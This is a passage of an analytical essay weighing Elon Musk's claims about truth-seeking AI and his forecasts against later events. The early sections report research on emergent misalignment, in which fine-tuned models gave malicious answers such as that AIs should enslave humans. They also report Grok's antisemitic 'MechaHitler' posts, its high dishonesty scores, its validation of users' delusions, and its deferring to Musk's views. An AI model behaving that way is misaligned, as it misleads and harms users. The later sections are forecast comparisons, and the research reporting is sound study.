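Musk's warning about lying has better evidence behind it than his argument from curiosity. He often illustrates it with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the crew to a monolith and to keep it secret from them, so it concluded that it should deliver them dead. Musk concludes that forcing an AI to lie, or to hold contradictory beliefs, can make it "go insane and do terrible things".

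In 2023 the argument rested on a film. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, reported an experiment with a similar result. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples concerned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The version *Nature* published in January 2026 reported a rate of up to 50 per cent in some cases.

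As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly malicious. The malice therefore depended on giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it and did not know they were getting it, not just on the code itself.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, found the same effect in models trained to give wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text quoting morally dubious characters, and they called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving one behave better. Training one misaligned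 model on about 120 good examples brought its rate of bad answers back to zero.

These results count against part of Alexander's dismissal of the Waluigi problem. He wrote in 2023 that it was very hard to make a model show the effect, and that the supposed examples were thought experiments or contrived. He noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it had never started praising Hitler. Researchers can now broadly reverse a model's character on demand by training it on a modest amount of data about a narrow subject. Models do seem to contain something like a general villainous character that a little training can bring out.

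But Musk argues that moral training itself creates the villain. He said that programming Luigi gives you Waluigi, so the remedy is to stop programming morality. OpenAI's researchers also found the effect in models that had never had safety training. The villain seems to come from the human writing that models learn from first, which is full of villains. A company that skipped the moral training would still have a model capable of acting like one, and would have done less to prevent it.

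A commitment to truth could also be reversed, even though the facts of physics can't be, because a model that can work out the right answer can also give a wrong one on purpose. Alexander made the same point about curiosity, joking that a Waluigi of Musk's AI would prefer boring moon rocks and sterilize the Earth.

The experiments support Musk's advice not to train an AI to mislead people. They give less support to his complaint about political correctness, the kind of lying he usually has in mind. Nobody in these studies trained a model to be tactful or to decline to take sides, and the security class control suggests that context matters a great deal. A company would have more cause to worry if it trained its model, for any political reason, to assert things the model represents as false.

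### What happened with Grok

Grok is the obvious example of the plan in practice. On 8 July 2025 its account on X praised Hitler, made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", and Yudkowsky and Soares connect the posts with that instruction. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code outside the language model. It said the update, which was live for 16 hours, had restored old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, Grok then put being engaging ahead of its values and echoed extremist users. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

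Any company could restore the wrong instructions by mistake, but the result points to a bigger problem for the plan. A few lines about tone were enough to make an AI that was supposed to care most about truth repeat racist conspiracy theories, so its care for truth cannot have gone very deep. This is what Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that nobody knows how to install a goal reliably. They also claim that an AI that really did put truth first would be dangerous, but the episode doesn't test that claim because Grok was not such an AI.

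Grok 4 came out the same week. *Fortune* reported that xAI had released it without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so outsiders could not see how it scored on honesty. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also described the model weighing posts by X users, including Musk. According to xAI, Grok reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on independent analysis.

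This behaviour was a natural result of asking a model for an opinion when its training had not settled whose opinion to give, but it was hardly the pursuit of truth. Musk had suggested a better policy in July 2023, when he said that an AI could respond to subjective questions by explaining which answer follows from which beliefs. Grok 4 instead answered the question "whose morality?" by adopting Musk's.

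xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, does measure honesty. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements that are meant to be believed. The company's main test is MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully, including under pressure to lie. In August 2025 the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest 71.9 per cent of the time, above the 50 per cent limit xAI had published a week earlier, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The limit offered little protection in this case, because xAI released the model anyway, arguing that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

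The scores have since become much better. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), in its revision of 17 August, reports dishonesty at 1.90 per cent, though that is almost three times Grok 4.5's 0.67 per cent. Sycophancy rose from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent. The company now uses a corrected version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. The correction is fair, but it means that nobody can tell how much of the fall from 71.9 per cent came from better behaviour and how much from more lenient scoring. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also lists in its contents a test of "epistemic bias", which sounds close to what Musk wanted in 2023, but the 4.6 card has no such test.

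SpaceXAI's sycophancy test checks whether the model drops a correct answer when a user confidently states a wrong one. It doesn't cover all the ways people can be wrong. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London studied how leading models respond to users with delusions, and found that Grok 4.1 was "extremely validating" and often added new material to the delusion, The Guardian (2026) reported in April. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were much better at refusing and redirecting the user. An AI that put truth first should have done well here, but Grok did worse than two rivals whose makers have made less ambitious promises. If truth-seeking is to justify Musk adding another company to the AI race, Grok needs to do better than its rivals.

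In January 2026, the *AI Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing the app, the website and the account on X. It criticized Grok's safety failures, poor age verification and failing content moderation. Most of these criticisms concern how the company runs its product, and a truth-seeking AI with poor age verification would have received the same criticism.

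None of these models is the AI that Musk described in July 2023. Alexander wondered how a maximally curious AI would help anyone do office work, and xAI has in effect dropped the question by training Grok to do it. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published in September, presents its most capable model for "coding and knowledge work", trained on tasks that take many hours, with "our best-calibrated safeguards to date". Those may be real improvements, but they come from building a reliable worker rather than a maximally curious AI. No one has tested whether a superintelligence that wanted above all to understand the universe would let people live in it, and the first real test would be dangerous.

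## Musk's forecasts compared with what happened

Musk has given many dates for the arrival of superintelligence, but none of them in the Fridman episode. He did make forecasts there about electricity, Tesla's cars and its robot, and these give a first idea of how reliable his dates are.

### Electricity, cars and a needle

At 1:11 Musk said that AI was short of silicon chips, that in about a year (late 2024) it would be short of voltage transformers instead, and that electricity in general would run short in about two (late 2025). He expected the transformer shortage to leave companies with more chips than they could plug in. Transformers help lower the voltage from perhaps 300,000 volts, when electricity reaches a data centre, to the roughly 0.7 volts a chip runs on. Musk said the industry that makes this equipment "is not used to rapid growth" (1:15).

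He was right about the direction. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. A year later the International Energy Agency found that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment were holding back data centres, as Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

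The details were less accurate. Chip packaging and memory are still scarce, so the power problem added to the chip problem rather than replacing it. Electricity is short where developers want to build, but not everywhere. American utilities were already waiting a year or more for large transformers in 2023, so that part of the forecast described an existing problem. Musk was still giving the warning in February 2026, when he told Patel that people from "software land" were about to get "a hard lesson in hardware".

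His forecast about Tesla's cars failed. At 2:08 he said it appeared that a Tesla would be able to drive better than a human even with Hardware 3, the computer in cars built from about 2019 to 2023. He gave no date, but in April 2026 he conceded that Hardware 3 cannot drive a car unsupervised. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said the computer's effective memory bandwidth, or how fast it moves data in and out of memory, is only about an eighth of its successor's, although Tesla had designed for a third, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He blamed a component from an outside supplier. IT之家 calculates that Hardware 3 moves about 28 gigabytes a second, about 40 per cent of the figure Tesla published in 2019.

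About 4 million cars have this computer, and some of their owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 for self-driving software, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). In October those owners were still waiting to hear whether they would get a free upgrade. Tesla skipped that question on its earnings call, although it ranked fifth among shareholders' questions, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). In December Musk agreed that owners could transfer the software to a new car and get a discount, but did not say how much or when.

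Newer Teslas do better. The company's robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Private owners must still watch the road, even with the software Tesla began sending out in late November. Tesla now promises these owners unsupervised driving around the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

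Musk also hoped that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would pick up a needle and thread it "just by looking". Asked how far away that was, he said "maybe a year" (2:11), which would have been November 2024. Two years after that date, there is no public sign that Optimus can do it. Tesla has started making the robot on a production line intended to produce a million a year, but Musk does not expect Tesla to make a useful Optimus at scale until around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that no humanoid robot now at work is anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person.

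When Fridman told Musk that Grok's list of his mistakes was mostly late products, Musk objected to the word "promised" but admitted, "I'm pathologically optimistic on schedule" (1:54). He also suggested that he eventually delivers. That is no longer true for cars with Hardware 3, which would need a different computer. In this small sample, his forecasts about an industry he buys from were more accurate than those about his own products, which he knows more about but also has more reason to be optimistic about.

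### The AGI dates

Musk's forecasts for AI use several definitions, and much of the confusion about his record comes from mixing them up.

| Forecast made | What he expected | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superintelligence, smarter than humans, in five or six years | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| July 2023 | AGI by 2029 | 2029 |
| 29 November 2023 | AI that can write as good a novel as J.K. Rowling, discover new physics or invent new technology, in "less than three years" | 29 November 2026 |
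| Spring 2024 | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| Spring 2024 | AI's total computing power exceeding that of all humans in five years | Spring 2029 |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, in 2025 or 2026 | End of 2026 |
| January 2026 | AGI in 2026 | End of 2026 |
| July 2026 | AI beyond the intelligence of all humans combined in about five years | Mid-2031 |
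| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of next year | End of 2027 |

Musk's forecast closest in time to the Fridman episode came three weeks later, in November 2023, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit (Rev, 2023). His interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, reminded him that he was famous for overstating how quickly things would happen, then asked for a date. Musk also said that "digital God" would arrive before courts decided the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In June 2025, a judge ruled for Meta in one of those cases before any such AI had arrived.

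The spring 2024 forecast got the most attention. News outlets such as KSL, in *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*, put "next year" in the headline. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, compared the forecast with Musk's August 2026 post and concluded that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) adds that Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each forecast and got no reply.

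Marcus is right about that delay, but he started counting from one of Musk's most aggressive dates. In July 2023 Musk expected superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. Within nine months he was instead predicting AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and he has since moved that date back by about two years. The July 2023 forecast may prove more accurate than the one that replaced it.

Musk's forecast for AI that surpasses all humans combined has slipped. He said it was five years away in spring 2024 and about five years away in July 2026. Headlines made the later forecast look more cautious than it was. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) implied a single threshold, which Musk had elsewhere placed in 2026. He meant the sum of all human intelligence, as *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (อินโฟเควสท์, 2026) reported.

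### The forecasts that have fallen due

AI was not smarter than any one human at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figures are good evidence of this, because the company had every reason to use such a system if it had one. In September 2026, it used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent, under human supervision. This very fast rise began after Musk's date had passed.

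The DealBook forecast fell due on 29 November 2026, and whether it was right depends on how Musk's definition is read. He first proposed "smarter than the smartest human at anything", then gave three examples, a novel, new physics *or* new technology. He has a good case if one of the three is enough, but he was wrong if AI has to beat the best people at everything.

On 23 November, six days before Musk's deadline, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). An algorithm is an invention, so there is a case that AI had invented new technology, as Musk forecast. The result would have established any computer scientist's reputation.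 An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859, appeared the same month. Musk's list did not include mathematics, but in 2023 that proof would have seemed a very demanding test.

The forecast about a novel is harder to judge. No AI has written one with a readership close to Rowling's, but readership depends on fame as well as quality. Marcus counts prizewinning fiction among the things AI cannot do, and wrote in early September that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024. The mathematical results came later, in November, but they have no bearing on his complaints that AI makes things up and cannot write a great book.

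Musk's forecasts of superintelligence and AGI in 2026 have less than four weeks left to come true. The superintelligence forecast will almost certainly fail by his own definition, because AI is still worse than a competent person at some ordinary tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put success at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

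An AI can be better than experts at planning experiments but much worse at judging research proposals, even though the two skills are closely related. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts' attempts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did worse in a November rerun, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

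Whether AGI arrived in 2026 depends more on the definition. This report uses AGI to mean AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and failing more than half the time on research tasks that take an afternoon counts against that. But an average adult could do almost none of those tasks, so someone who uses that comparison could reasonably say AGI arrived some time ago. Musk has used the term without settling on either standard, which makes his AGI dates easier to defend and less informative.

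### The new-physics test

In the Fridman episode, Musk proposed a firmer standard, that an AI which cannot figure out new physics has not equalled humans (0:38). Passing this test would not show that AI has equalled humans, because an AI might discover some physics and still be unable to do much else that people do.

One candidate for a pass came in February 2026, in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* by Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and colleagues. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. Physicists had generally taken single-minus amplitudes to be zero. The researchers worked out a few cases by hand and got long, messy expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model proved it.

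In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem shows that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

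Both results work out the consequences of theories that physicists already had. Most physicists spend their careers doing this, and that work counts as physics, so on an ordinary reading AI passed Musk's test in 2026. The gluon result is a weaker pass because people chose the problem and did the first calculations.

Musk may have had a harder test in mind. He described physics as finding out how reality works, and he was answering a question about uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics. No human has done that either, so it can't be the standard for equalling humans. A fairer but still demanding test would be to propose a new law or particle that experiments then confirm. People have done that many times, but there is no clear case yet of an AI doing it. The experiments can also take decades, however quickly the AI thinks.

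### Forecasters who expected slower progress

In October 2023, a month before the episode, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Taken together, the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Musk's DealBook forecast, made within weeks of the survey, was about twenty years earlier than the researchers' 50 per cent date, but he used a lower standard that left out physical work.

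Who did better depends on the scoring method. Yes-or-no forecasts are commonly judged by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Musk said AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. If "probably" means 70 per cent and the outcome is counted as no, he scores 0.49, while a sceptic who gave it 5 per cent scores 0.0025. Sceptics score much better than Musk on every date that has clearly passed.

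Measuring the distance between the forecast and the actual date can give the opposite result. If AI that meets the researchers' definition arrives before about 2037, the midpoint between late 2026 and 2047, Musk's date will have been closer than theirs, even though each of his forecasts that could be checked was wrong. But this method favors anyone who always predicts that something is a year or two away. Such predictions are wrong every year until the last one, and they are of little use to a listener deciding what to do this year.

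Some people who expected slower progress have moved towards Musk's forecasts. Earlier in the year Patel, who questioned Musk in February, had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That date is later than most of Musk's but close to the ones Musk gave in July 2023.

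Others have not moved nearly as far. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Forecasters disagree partly about how much AI can speed up its own development. Erdil has argued that research needs computing power and experiments as well as ideas, so automating the thinking removes only one of the limits. People who expect faster progress think better AI will find ways round the other limits or need fewer experiments.

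METR's assessment of Anthropic in November is some of the best evidence on this question. The evaluators thought that most of the doubling in the pace of improvement probably came from AI helping with the research, so the feedback that Musk's dates depend on is real. But their estimate covers well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the pace may not double again. If the remaining work is mostly like judging research proposals or threading needles, Erdil's date is more plausible than Musk's.

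Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert. So someone who thinks Musk is probably wrong by more than a decade can still have good reason to want safety measures ready within two years.
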